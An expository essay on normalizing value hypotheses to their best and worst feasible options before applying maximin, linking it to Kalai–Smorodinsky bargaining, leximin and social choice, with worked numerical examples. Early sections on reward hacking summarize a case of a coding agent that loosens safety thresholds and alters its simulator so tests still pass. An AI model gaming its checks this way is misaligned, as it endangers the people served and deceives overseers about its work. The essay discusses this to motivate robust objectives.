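# Range normalization over the feasible options before maximin across value hypotheses

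## Why a worst-case choice among value hypotheses needs a common scale

Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty that picks the option whose worst possible score is highest. The uncertainty may be about facts or about value. An agent can know quite well what each of its actions will bring about and still not know which results are worth having. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Engineers who train AI systems face a similar problem when their data fit several reward functions equally well.

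A value hypothesis is a candidate account of what is valuable, expressed as a utility function that assigns a number to every option. An option is anything the agent could choose, either a single act or a policy (a plan for every situation the agent may meet). The options the agent can carry out make up its feasible set, or menu. The agent may also have a credence in each hypothesis, meaning a probability that the hypothesis is right. Maximin doesn't use credences, which is much of its appeal when nobody can defend any particular ones. MacAskill and colleagues mention in passing that, under uncertainty about facts, one might maximize expected value when one has definite credences and use maximin when one has no clue what credences to assign.

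### Why take the worst case

Most of the motivation comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A designer who cannot write down the true goal writes down a proxy instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the proxy fails for language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where a high proxy reward is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

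*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would have left the grid about as safe as before.

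Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must carry for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes a designer would have to list before reaching one the agent can attain, which could be millions or billions in a complex environment. The simplest version of the theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing clusters of similar outcomes to share a value, and argue that the second factor may stay just as large. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information allows some proxy that does good, provided the agent optimizes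 it only weakly. However, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization will start to do harm.

One response is maximin, in which the agent keeps a list of value hypotheses instead of trusting a single proxy, and judges each option by its lowest score across the list. If the true account of value is on the list, an option's true score can't be lower than its worst-case score, so raising the worst-case score raises the minimum that the true score can take. An option that exploits a flaw in one hypothesis gains nothing if it scores low under another.

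Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply this to reinforcement learning. Their list contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy over the situations a reference policy visits, and they train the agent against the least favourable one. The correlation does not constrain rewards in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low and the agent has a strong reason to avoid them. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method, which maximizes the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Their policies also had higher average reward and lower variance over a wide range of correlations, which counts for more than the worst-case result because they trained for the worst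 case directly.

Maximin protects only against the possibilities its hypotheses cover. The worst-case score over a fixed set of hypotheses is itself a fixed objective, so if every hypothesis overrates the same bad outcome, a strong optimizer can still end up there. Even when maximin works, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that it generally leads to conservative policies, because the agent optimizes against the worst possible reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which tested a worst-case planner in a grid world, gives the example of a robot that stays out of lava by avoiding unfamiliar terrain, and so also passes up a giant pot of gold.

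*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, and justifies this by saying that over-optimization will not occur as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This reasoning also requires the reward models and the true reward to share a scale, since otherwise "overestimate" has no meaning. Reward models trained on the same data to predict the same thing may roughly share one, but two rival accounts of value might not.

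### What a utility function leaves open

The usual way to put numbers on value goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it runs through lotteries. A lottery is a choice among options made with fixed probabilities, for instance a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out their four axioms for preferences among lotteries:

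- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L1 is at least as good as L2, and L2 as L3, then L1 is at least as good as L3.
- Continuity: if L2 lies between L1 and L3, some mixture of L1 and L3 is exactly as good as L2.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. This function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so ku + m represents the same preferences for any positive number k and any number m. The multiplier k changes the unit and the constant m moves the zero, as when one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

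Take a menu of four options, a, b, c and e, and two value hypotheses, H1 and H2.

| Option | H1 | H2 | Lower score | H2 in hundreds | Lower score with H2 in hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 7 | 450 | **7** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| c | 5 | 700 | 5 | 7 | **5** |
| e | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

H1's value of 7 for b means that, if H1 is right, b for certain is exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of e. Likewise, H2's value of 450 for b means that, if H2 is right, b is as good as a 45% chance of e and a 55% chance of a. These equivalences hold under any change of zero or unit, and they are the only information the numbers contain.

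Maximin on the raw numbers picks b, whose lower score is 7. Dividing H2's scores by 100, so that 450 becomes 4.5, changes none of H2's preferences among options or lotteries, but maximin then picks c.

In the raw version, H1 has nearly all the influence because its numbers are small. For every option except a, the lower score is the H1 score. If lotteries are also allowed, the raw rule picks a mixture of about 98% a, which is H1's favourite, and 2% b. Adding the utilities instead favours hypotheses with large numbers. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines someone with a tiny credence in "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. In a naive expected-utility sum, that theory outweighs the rest, however unlikely it is.

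Moving the zero point of a reward scale distorts a worst-case choice as much as changing the unit does. *Inverse Reward Design*, which works through this problem in an appendix, states that "rewards need a reference point." Suppose the designers shift each candidate reward so that one particular action scores 0 under all of them. A worst-case planner will then take that action unless another scores higher under every candidate, because any action that scores lower under even one candidate now has a negative worst score. In the four-option menu, no option beats another under both hypotheses, so any of the four can become the maximin choice if it is assigned the zero, without changing the reward differences between options under H1 or H2. The same shift does not affect a choice by expected reward.

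Social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences or welfare of several people, makes that difference between the two rules precise. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison, which carry over from people to hypotheses. In a level comparison, we check whether one option under H1 scores at least as high as some option under H2. In a unit comparison, we check how large a gain under H1 is relative to a gain under H2. Neither comparison is meaningful if we can rescale and shift each hypothesis's utilities separately.

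Ranking options by expected value requires a common unit across the hypotheses, but not a common zero. If the agent has credence ½ in each hypothesis, adding 300 to every H2 score raises every option's expected value by 150 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Changing the unit can change the ranking. On the raw numbers, e has the highest expected value, 500, but if H2 scores are expressed in hundreds, c has the highest, 6. MacAskill and colleagues, who defend an expectation rule for moral theories, accordingly discuss unit comparability and set level comparability aside.

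Maximin requires comparing levels of value across hypotheses. To find the lower score of b, the agent has to judge whether 7 under H1 is less than 450 under H2. The rule can work on rankings alone, without units, if the levels are already comparable. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come on separate scales, so their levels are not comparable at the outset. Aligning the levels along the whole of two such scales requires fixing both the zeros and the units. Agreement on units alone isn't enough, because shifting the zero of one scale can change the choice. If H2 stays in hundreds and the agent adds 3 to each of its scores, the lower scores become 3, 7, 5 and 0, and the choice changes from c back to b.

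Observing more of what people do won't supply a common scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that a person's best policy stays the same under every positive affine change to their reward function, so observers cannot tell such functions apart even from perfect records of behaviour.

Noisy choices between pairs of responses, the usual data for training language models, provide slightly more information. The standard model makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between two rewards. The choices therefore give information about units, but not about the zero point, because adding a constant to all the rewards of one type of user changes no prediction. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that if the combined ranking must be the same for every reward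 function consistent with the data, then the rewards of different types must be combined by an affine rule, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. This rules out maximin. However, the proof covers only rules that score a response from its own rewards. As Shirali and colleagues note, it does not cover the Borda count, a voting method that scores an option by how often it beats the alternatives. Rescaling by the best and worst options falls outside the theorem for the same reason, and it likewise makes the verdict on an option depend on which other options are counted.

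### Three ways to fix the scale

Maximin across value hypotheses therefore needs a common scale that the hypotheses do not supply, and there are three main proposals for choosing one. Narrow normalization sets the scale by scoring the worst feasible option 0 and the best 1 under each hypothesis. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* applies this to the policies the agent can follow, since those are what it actually controls, and Alamdari and colleagues rescale reward functions the same way. Broad normalization also uses the best and worst options, but takes them from a wider set of options or decision situations that stays the same when the feasible options change. Armstrong mentions such a set in connection with his joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. The third proposal replaces best and worst with another measure, such as the variance of the scores or the distance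 from the average option to the best one. Liu and colleagues do this by giving all their candidate rewards the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The particular mean and standard deviation they choose do not affect the resulting policy, but only because all the candidates share them. Most of these measures come from work on weighted sums, which need only a common unit, so a maximin agent that adopts one must also choose a common zero.

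## How range normalization turns maximin into an equal-share compromise

Narrow normalization comes down to a short formula. If U_i(a) is the value of option a under hypothesis i, the normalized score of a is

u_i(a) = (U_i(a) − min U_i) / (max U_i − min U_i),

where the minimum and the maximum run over the menu. The agent then applies maximin to these scores. The formula assumes that each hypothesis ranks at least one option above another, since otherwise it would divide by zero.

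Rescaling a hypothesis now leaves u_i unchanged. If kU_i + m replaces U_i, the constant m cancels in both subtractions and the factor k cancels in the division.

The score also has a meaning that doesn't depend on any particular utility function. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont 2012) defines it from preferences alone, as the probability of the best option in the equivalent lottery described earlier. For b, that probability is 70% under H1 and 45% under H2. Comparing scores across hypotheses therefore means comparing probabilities, which are at least the same kind of thing. But treating a 45% chance of the best option under H2 as counting for less than a 70% chance of the best option under H1 requires a further assumption, which neither hypothesis supports.

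On the four-option menu the normalized scores are:

| Option | H1 | H2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.7 | **0.5** |
| e | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Maximin picks c, whatever units the two hypotheses were originally written in. Earlier, writing H2 in hundreds also led to c, but only because it happened to make both scales run from 0 to 10.

### Mixing options by lottery

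The agent can do better than c if it may choose by lottery. A lottery's normalized score is the average of its options' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Finding the best lottery is then a linear program, meaning a problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. Standard software solves such problems quickly even for large menus. Let p_a, p_b, p_c and p_e be the probabilities of the four options, and let t be a score that the lottery reaches under both hypotheses. The agent makes t as large as possible subject to these constraints:

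- Under H1, p_a + 0.7p_b + 0.5p_c ≥ t.
- Under H2, 0.45p_b + 0.7p_c + p_e ≥ t.
- The four probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1.

With more hypotheses, the program has one such inequality for each. In this example, the solution is a lottery that picks b with probability 4/9 and c with probability 5/9. Its normalized score is 5.3/9, or about 0.589, under both hypotheses. On the original scales, the lottery is worth 5.89 if H1 is right and 589 if H2 is right.

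No lottery does better. With a weight of 5/9 on H1 and 4/9 on H2, the weighted average score is 0.556 for a, 0.589 for b, 0.589 for c and 0.444 for e. A lottery's weighted average can't exceed that of its best option, so no lottery can score more than 0.589 under both hypotheses.

The two weights behave like credences. An agent with credence 5/9 in H1 that maximized expected normalized score would rank b and c equally, above the other options. But the weights come from the shape of the menu, not from evidence about H1.

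### Why two hypotheses end up equal

When there are two hypotheses and the agent can choose lotteries over the options, maximin always produces equal scores. Suppose the maximin lottery scored higher under H1 than under H2. Its H2 score would then be below 1, because no score exceeds 1. The agent could shift a little probability to the option that is best under H2, which scores 1 there. This would raise the H2 score, and a small enough shift would leave the H1 score above it. The lower score would have gone up, so the original lottery wasn't the maximin choice. The same reasoning applies with the hypotheses swapped.

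It also follows that no other lottery dominates the maximin choice. A lottery that matched it under one hypothesis and beat it under the other would have the same minimum score, so it would also be a maximin choice. But its two scores would be unequal, which is impossible because every maximin choice has equal scores.

With n hypotheses, the agent can guarantee an expected score of at least 1/n under each by picking one hypothesis at random, with equal probability, and carrying out the option that is best under it. Under each hypothesis, the best option scores 1 and has at least a 1/n chance of being chosen, and no option scores below 0. The maximin lottery's lowest expected score is therefore at least 1/n. It is exactly 1/n if the menu consists of n options, each scoring 1 under a different hypothesis and 0 under the others, because any lottery's expected scores across the hypotheses then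 add up to 1.

Maximin can guarantee more than 1/n when hypotheses share favourites, because the number of hypotheses matters less than the number of different options needed to include a favourite of each. Suppose that 99 hypotheses share a favourite and one dissents. An even coin flip between the two favourites scores at least ½ under all 100. If each side's favourite scores 0 under the other side's hypotheses and there are no other options, the coin flip is also the maximin choice, and the 99 hypotheses count for no more than the one. This can look like a virtue if someone padded the list with near-copies of one view, since the copies gain nothing, but it can look like a serious defect if the 99 are independent attempts that converged on the same answer, since the agent then discards good evidence.

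### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Bargaining theory has a rule of almost the same form. In 1950, John Nash described a bargaining problem in terms of the utilities the parties can reach by agreement and a disagreement point, which lists the utilities they receive if they fail to agree. The ideal point lists the most each party could get from an agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. Howard Raiffa proposed in 1953 that two parties should gain in proportion to their greatest possible gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that only this solution satisfies a certain set of four axioms.

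Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, writes the solution as a maximin rule. The rule divides each party's gain over the disagreement point by that party's greatest possible gain, then selects the agreement whose lowest ratio is highest. If the parties are hypotheses, the disagreement point consists of their worst values on the menu, and the ideal point consists of their best, then this ratio is exactly u_i.

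For two hypotheses, the solution can be drawn on a graph with the H1 score on the horizontal axis and the H2 score on the vertical axis. The four options are points, and the lotteries over them fill the polygon with those points as corners. Its upper right boundary runs from a through b and c to e. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last point in the polygon along the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. After normalization, this line is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and it crosses the boundary between b and c at (0.589, 0.589). On the raw scales, the line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 1000) and crosses the boundary at the same lottery.

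Nash's solution maximizes the product of the gains. With gains measured from the worst scores on this menu, it gives b a probability of 15% and c 85%, which scores 0.53 under H1 and 0.66 under H2. Adding up the normalized scores picks c outright. All three rules give similar results here, but they can differ more in other cases. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, works out how far apart such solutions can be when the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky differ most when the feasible set is the polygon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Nash's solution is then (0.5, 1), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the equal-share point (2/3, 2/3). Moving from the first to the second lowers the second player's score by a third of the range and raises the first player's by a sixth. Steinerberger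 suggests that Nash's solution perhaps overemphasizes the second player's advantage in this case, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores it.

Adding the scores can go wrong in the opposite direction. If the feasible outcomes include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.01), the sum is highest at (1, 0.01), so a surplus of 0.01 decides the choice and the second score stays near 0. The equal-share solution is close to (0.5, 0.5). Sprumont makes a related complaint about two people with opposite preferences over two options. The sum of their normalized utilities is 1 for either option and for a coin flip between them, so the sum doesn't rank the flip above either option, even though the flip gives both people a chance.

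That complaint rests on fairness to people, so it is weaker when the parties are hypotheses. At most one hypothesis is right, and nobody is wronged if the choice scores 0 under a false one. Caution still gives an agent that can't tell which is false a reason to flip the coin, because doing so limits how badly its choice can score in expectation, whichever hypothesis is right.

Range normalization fixes only the ends of each scale, so the relative positions of the options in between still affect the result. Suppose that, under H2, b were worth 600 and c 850, instead of 450 and 700, with a and e as before. The best lottery would then be b with probability 7/9 and c with probability 2/9, scoring about 0.656 under both hypotheses. This lottery is closer to a, the best option under H1, because b and c are now closer in value to the best option under H2. Kıbrıs reports the general result that,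 with two parties, one party's payoff rises when the other becomes more risk-averse. Similarly, if compromises are nearly as good as the best option under a hypothesis, that hypothesis moves the choice less toward its best option.

### The disagreement point

In a negotiation, any party can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing to agree, as Kıbrıs points out. Range normalization replaces this point with the worst score under each hypothesis, and usually no option produces all of those scores at once. On the four-option menu, (0, 0) would require an option that is worst under both hypotheses, but option a is worst under H2 and best under H1, and e is the reverse. Lotteries don't come close to (0, 0) either, because the two scores of every lottery on this menu add up to at least 1.

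The solution depends strongly on the choice of this point, as *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) notes. Suppose the menu also includes a default option worth 5 under H1 and 0 under H2. Its normalized scores are 0.5 and 0. It extends neither range, so the other scores don't change and the best lottery is still 4/9 b and 5/9 c.

A bargain that starts from the default gives quite a different result. Among the outcomes that score at least 0.5 under H1, the highest H2 score is 0.7, so the ideal point is (1, 0.7). The line from the default at (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.7) leaves the feasible set at about (0.76, 0.36), which is a lottery of roughly 20% a and 80% b. The bargain divides only the gains above the default, so it preserves the default's score of 0.5 under H1.

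If an agent has a natural default, such as doing nothing, one could argue for measuring gains from that default, but this brings back the bias toward the zero-scoring action that *Inverse Reward Design* described. Measuring gains from the worst score under each hypothesis avoids favouring any one action in this way, but the baseline changes whenever a new option scores lower under some hypothesis than all the existing ones.

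Other fields have also had to choose a reference point when none is given. In optimization with several objectives, a standard choice is the nadir point, which takes the worst value of each objective among the undominated options only. On the four-option menu, this is the same point as the list of worst scores, because none of the four options is dominated. *Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2011) extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to bargaining problems without a given disagreement outcome, so that the solution selects a disagreement outcome along with the compromise.

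The closest match to the agent's rule is Sprumont's rule from social choice theory. It measures each person's utility on a scale from the worst to the best of the acceptable options, then ranks each option by its lowest score. This is the formula for u_i with people in place of hypotheses, and it uses no disagreement point. Sprumont credits the modern form of the idea to Kalai and Smorodinsky. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) applies maximin to utilities normalized by each person's abilities, and notes that this rule maximizes the same objective as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

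Sprumont also describes a rule by Klaus Nehring that is even closer to the case of a single uncertain agent, because it applies to one decision-maker who has no idea which state of the world is the true one. The rule assigns a separate imaginary decision-maker to each extreme belief about the state, and selects the undominated lottery that equalizes their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Three or more hypotheses

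With three hypotheses, equal scores and the highest lowest score can come apart. Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, gives an example that amounts to a menu of three options:

| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lottery that gives x probability p and y probability q scores p under H1, q under H2 and p + q under H3. These scores are equal only if p and q are both 0, so requiring strict equality forces the agent to choose z, the worst option under every hypothesis. In the three-dimensional version of the diagram, the line to the ideal point meets the feasible set only at its starting point.

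Maximin avoids this because it raises the lowest score as far as possible and doesn't require the scores to be equal. Here it selects an even coin flip between x and y, which scores 0.5 under H1, 0.5 under H2 and 1 under H3. Reducing the H3 score wouldn't help under H1 or H2. The equal scores in the two-hypothesis case were a by-product of maximin, which no longer equalizes scores once two hypotheses can conflict while a third agrees with both.

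Roth proved that with three or more parties (here, hypotheses), no rule can always avoid dominated lotteries, treat all hypotheses alike, and never lower any score when the menu grows without changing the best and worst scores. On the menu above, an undominated lottery mixes only x and y, so it scores 1 under H3. Now add an option that scores 1 under H1, 1 under H2 and 0 under H3. The enlarged menu is symmetric among the three hypotheses, so a rule that treats them alike must give them equal scores, and the highest equal score is 2/3. The H3 score therefore falls from 1 to 2/3, even though the agent lost no option and the best and worst scores stayed the same. Maximin with range normalization fails the third demand, though it meets all three when there are only two hypotheses.

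Maximin also has a gap, because it compares options only by their lowest score. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, give a three-party example in which one alternative yields utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 and another yields 0.6 for each party. The remaining alternatives either favour a single party or give nobody anything, and no lottery guarantees more than 0.6. Maximin is indifferent between the first two alternatives, although the first dominates the second. Strict equality does worse, because it requires the second.

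Leximin fixes this problem. To compare two options, the agent lists each option's scores from lowest to highest. The option with the higher lowest score wins. If the lowest scores are equal, the agent compares the second-lowest, then the third-lowest if those are also equal, and so on. In the example, the two lowest scores are 0.6 for both options, so the option whose third score is 0.7 beats the one whose third score is 0.6. A dominated option can never win, because raising one score without lowering any other always moves an option up the ranking.

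Leximin also selects a single list of scores when lotteries are available. If two different lists tied for first place, an even mixture of the lotteries that produce them would rank above both. More than one lottery may still produce the winning list, for instance when two options score the same under every hypothesis.

*Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) describes a step-by-step way of finding the leximin solution. Adapted to hypotheses, the steps are as follows.

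1. Raise a common minimum for all the scores until it can go no higher. This is the linear program from before.
2. Find the hypotheses whose scores can't rise any further without pushing another score below the minimum, and freeze their scores there.
3. Raise the minimum for the remaining hypotheses, keeping the frozen scores where they are, and repeat until every score is frozen.

At least one hypothesis gets stuck in each round. Otherwise, each hypothesis would have a lottery that raised its score while keeping the others at or above the minimum, and mixing these lotteries would lift all the scores above the minimum. The procedure therefore ends after at most n rounds. On the menu of x, y and z, the minimum rises to 0.5, where H1 and H2 are stuck, and the H3 score then rises to 1.

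*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to any number of parties by applying leximin to normalized utilities, and shows that this is the only solution with a short list of properties. For two parties, it coincides with the original solution. The extension keeps the choice undominated, but Roth's result still applies, since the H3 score again falls from 1 to 2/3 when the fourth option is added.

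### Choosing without a lottery

If the agent may not randomize, it goes back to comparing the options one by one. This is trivial to compute for a short menu, but several of the properties above no longer hold. On the four-option menu, the agent chooses c, with unequal scores of 0.5 and 0.7. None of the four options has equal scores, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in its strict form doesn't exist there. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, note that the standard definition fails in this way for finite sets of alternatives and must be reformulated. Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, provide axioms for a version that covers finite sets. Maximin and leximin work without reformulation, since at least one option in any finite list has the highest minimum score.

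Without lotteries, the guarantee of 1/n also fails. On a menu of only a and e, both options have a lowest score of 0, and leximin can't separate them either, because each has one score of 0 and one of 1. If we add an option that scores 0.02 under both hypotheses, maximin picks it, although it is almost the worst available under either hypothesis. With lotteries, the agent would flip a coin between a and e and expect 0.5 under each hypothesis. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) makes a similar criticism of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which can keep the overall gain very small when much greater gains are possible. In the extreme case, where one player can gain only if the others gain nothing, everyone has to stay at the default. Lotteries rule out that extreme, so an agent whose hypotheses conflict sharply has a practical reason to use them.

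The lottery's score of 0.589 is only an expected score, so it describes the lottery before the draw. Afterward, the agent carries out either b, whose lower score is 0.45, or c, whose lower score is 0.5. By the standard the agent would use without lotteries, neither result is better than simply choosing c. If the draw selects b and the agent then applies maximin again to the single options, it will switch to c, and the H1 score will drop from the expected 0.589 to 0.5. To get the lottery's benefit, the agent has to commit to the result of the draw.

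The defence is that each hypothesis values lotteries by their expected utility. If H1 is right, the lottery is as good as a 58.9% chance of a and a 41.1% chance of e, and the same holds for H2 with a and e exchanged. An agent that faces the same choice many times can also do without a lottery if the values of its separate choices add up. It can choose b four times out of every nine and c the other five times, which guarantees an average score of 0.589 under both hypotheses.

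## The case for scaling to the options at hand

The formula for the normalized score uses the available options to set the scale, which needs justification. The main defences are axiomatic. They list properties that a reasonable rule should have, then prove that only one rule has them all. Kalai and Smorodinsky did this for two bargainers, and Sprumont did it for a society of any size. Similar work exists for a single decision-maker who doesn't know the true state of the world.

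### Monotonicity instead of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky took Nash's four axioms and changed one of them. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, states Nash's axioms for two parties who face a set of attainable utility pairs and a disagreement point:

- Pareto optimality: no other attainable pair gives one party more without giving the other less.
- Symmetry: if the parties have the same disagreement utility, and swapping their utilities in every attainable pair leaves the set unchanged, the solution gives them equal utilities.
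- Scale invariance: a positive affine change to either party's utilities changes the solution in the same way and in no other.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the set shrinks, the disagreement point stays the same and the old solution is still attainable, then it is still the solution.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. In place of independence they put a different requirement:

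- Monotonicity: if the set grows while the disagreement point and the ideal point stay the same, neither party's utility falls.

Roth points out that their own version was stronger. It ensures that a party does not end up worse off when the set grows without changing the best outcome the other party could attain, even if the first party's own best outcome improves. For two parties, the weaker version is enough to prove the theorem.

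Nash's rule violates monotonicity. If the attainable pairs fill the polygon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select (0.75, 0.75). If the set then grows to the polygon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1), the ideal point is still (1, 1), and whatever the first party receives above 0, the second party can receive more than before. Yet Nash's rule moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers the second party's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to about (0.77, 0.77), so both parties gain. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* treats independence and monotonicity as rival principles. Among the rules that satisfy the other three axioms, only Nash's satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity.

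The uniqueness proof for two parties is short. Demuynck gives it in full, and it runs as follows.

1. Enlarge the attainable set by letting the parties throw utility away, down to the disagreement point. This adds no undominated pair and doesn't move the ideal point. By monotonicity, neither party does worse in the enlarged set. Since the original solution was undominated, the solution must be the same in both sets.
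2. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). By scale invariance, solving the rescaled problem also solves the original.
3. Let (t, t) be the highest attainable point on the diagonal, and consider the smaller set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (t, t) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so its solution gives the parties equal utilities, and by Pareto optimality the solution is (t, t).
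4. The enlarged set contains this smaller set and has the same disagreement and ideal points. By monotonicity, each party therefore gets at least t in the enlarged set. No attainable point there gives both parties at least t and one of them more, so the solution is again (t, t).

On the four-option menu, t is about 0.589. The smaller set in step 3 is the one the agent would face if it could choose only a, e and the winning lottery between b and c, or throw value away.

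Imai's extension to any number of parties restores a limited form of Nash's independence axiom: removing unchosen options must not change the solution as long as the ideal point stays the same. Range normalization has this property because the scores in between don't change if the best and worst scores don't.

Both theorems use the ideal point to limit when an axiom applies. Monotonicity doesn't apply when enlarging the set improves anyone's best outcome, and Imai's independence doesn't apply when shrinking the set worsens anyone's best outcome. Neither theorem justifies this special treatment of best outcomes, so it needs a separate argument.

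### What a party can aspire to

The usual explanation comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who objected to Nash's independence axiom in 1957. Driesen illustrates the objection with two parties who can reach any pair of utilities that add up to at most 1. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give each party 0.5. If the second party's utility is then capped at 0.5, the old solution is still attainable, so Nash's rule keeps it. The second party now gets the most it could, while the first gets only half of the most it could get. Luce and Raiffa thought that a party's best attainable outcome sets what it can reasonably aspire to, and so affects the agreement. With lower aspirations, the second party should be ready to settle for less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first party 2/3 and the second 1/3, which is two-thirds of the most each could get.

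On this view, only relative aspirations matter. Driesen argues that if both parties' best outcomes fall in the same proportion, neither has an obvious reason to demand more than before. Maximin on normalized scores works the same way. If the worst scores stay fixed and every hypothesis's range shrinks by the same factor, the remaining options' normalized scores all rise by a common factor, so the same option still has the highest minimum. With the worst scores fixed, removing options therefore changes the choice among the rest only if some ranges shrink proportionally more than others.

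The idea has some empirical background as a description of bargainers, since Roth mentions that H. W. Crott proposed the same solution in 1971 on the basis of experiments. But Driesen says his argument assumes real negotiations, in which the participants' psychology affects the result. Value hypotheses have no psychology that would lead them to settle for less when their prospects worsen.

The aspiration argument doesn't depend on the psychology, though. Suppose the parties are two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and the cap rules out the options that rank highest under H2. If H2 is true, the agent can now achieve at most 0.5. The old choice would secure all of that if H2 is true, but only half of what is achievable if H1 is true. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice secures two-thirds of what is achievable in either case. An agent that cares about how much of the achievable value it secures therefore has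 a reason to change its choice.

If H2 is true, the move lowers the value of the result from 0.5 to 1/3, and the agent makes it only because it lost options it wasn't going to choose. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the agent should care about the value it gets or the share of the available value it gets, and the bargaining theorems don't establish which.

### When a third option creates a compromise

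Sprumont gives a different argument for scaling to the options at hand. His rule uses only people's preferences among lotteries over a set of acceptable options, and he offers two reasons for ignoring everything outside that set. People's preferences about arbitrary other options may be hard to find out, and a large, unstructured collection of options has no natural reference point outside the set. Both reasons apply fairly well to value hypotheses. A hypothesis may have clear implications for the options at hand but doubtful ones for outcomes nobody has thought through.

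"Acceptable" is narrower than "feasible". Sprumont also requires the options to be just, in a weak sense close to "lawful", and he calls the question of which options qualify a fundamental ethical issue. People with different interests may still agree on what is lawful, but an agent's conflicting value hypotheses may also differ on which options are acceptable, so the agent has more reason to scale over all the feasible options.

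His axioms are as follows.

- Pareto Principle: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society. If someone also strictly prefers x, society strictly prefers x.
- Anonymity: exchanging preferences among the members of society leaves its ranking unchanged.
- Preference for Compromise: suppose that some members prefer x to y and all the others prefer y to x. If each member finds z strictly better than the worse of the two and no better than the better one, then society ranks z at least as high as one of them.
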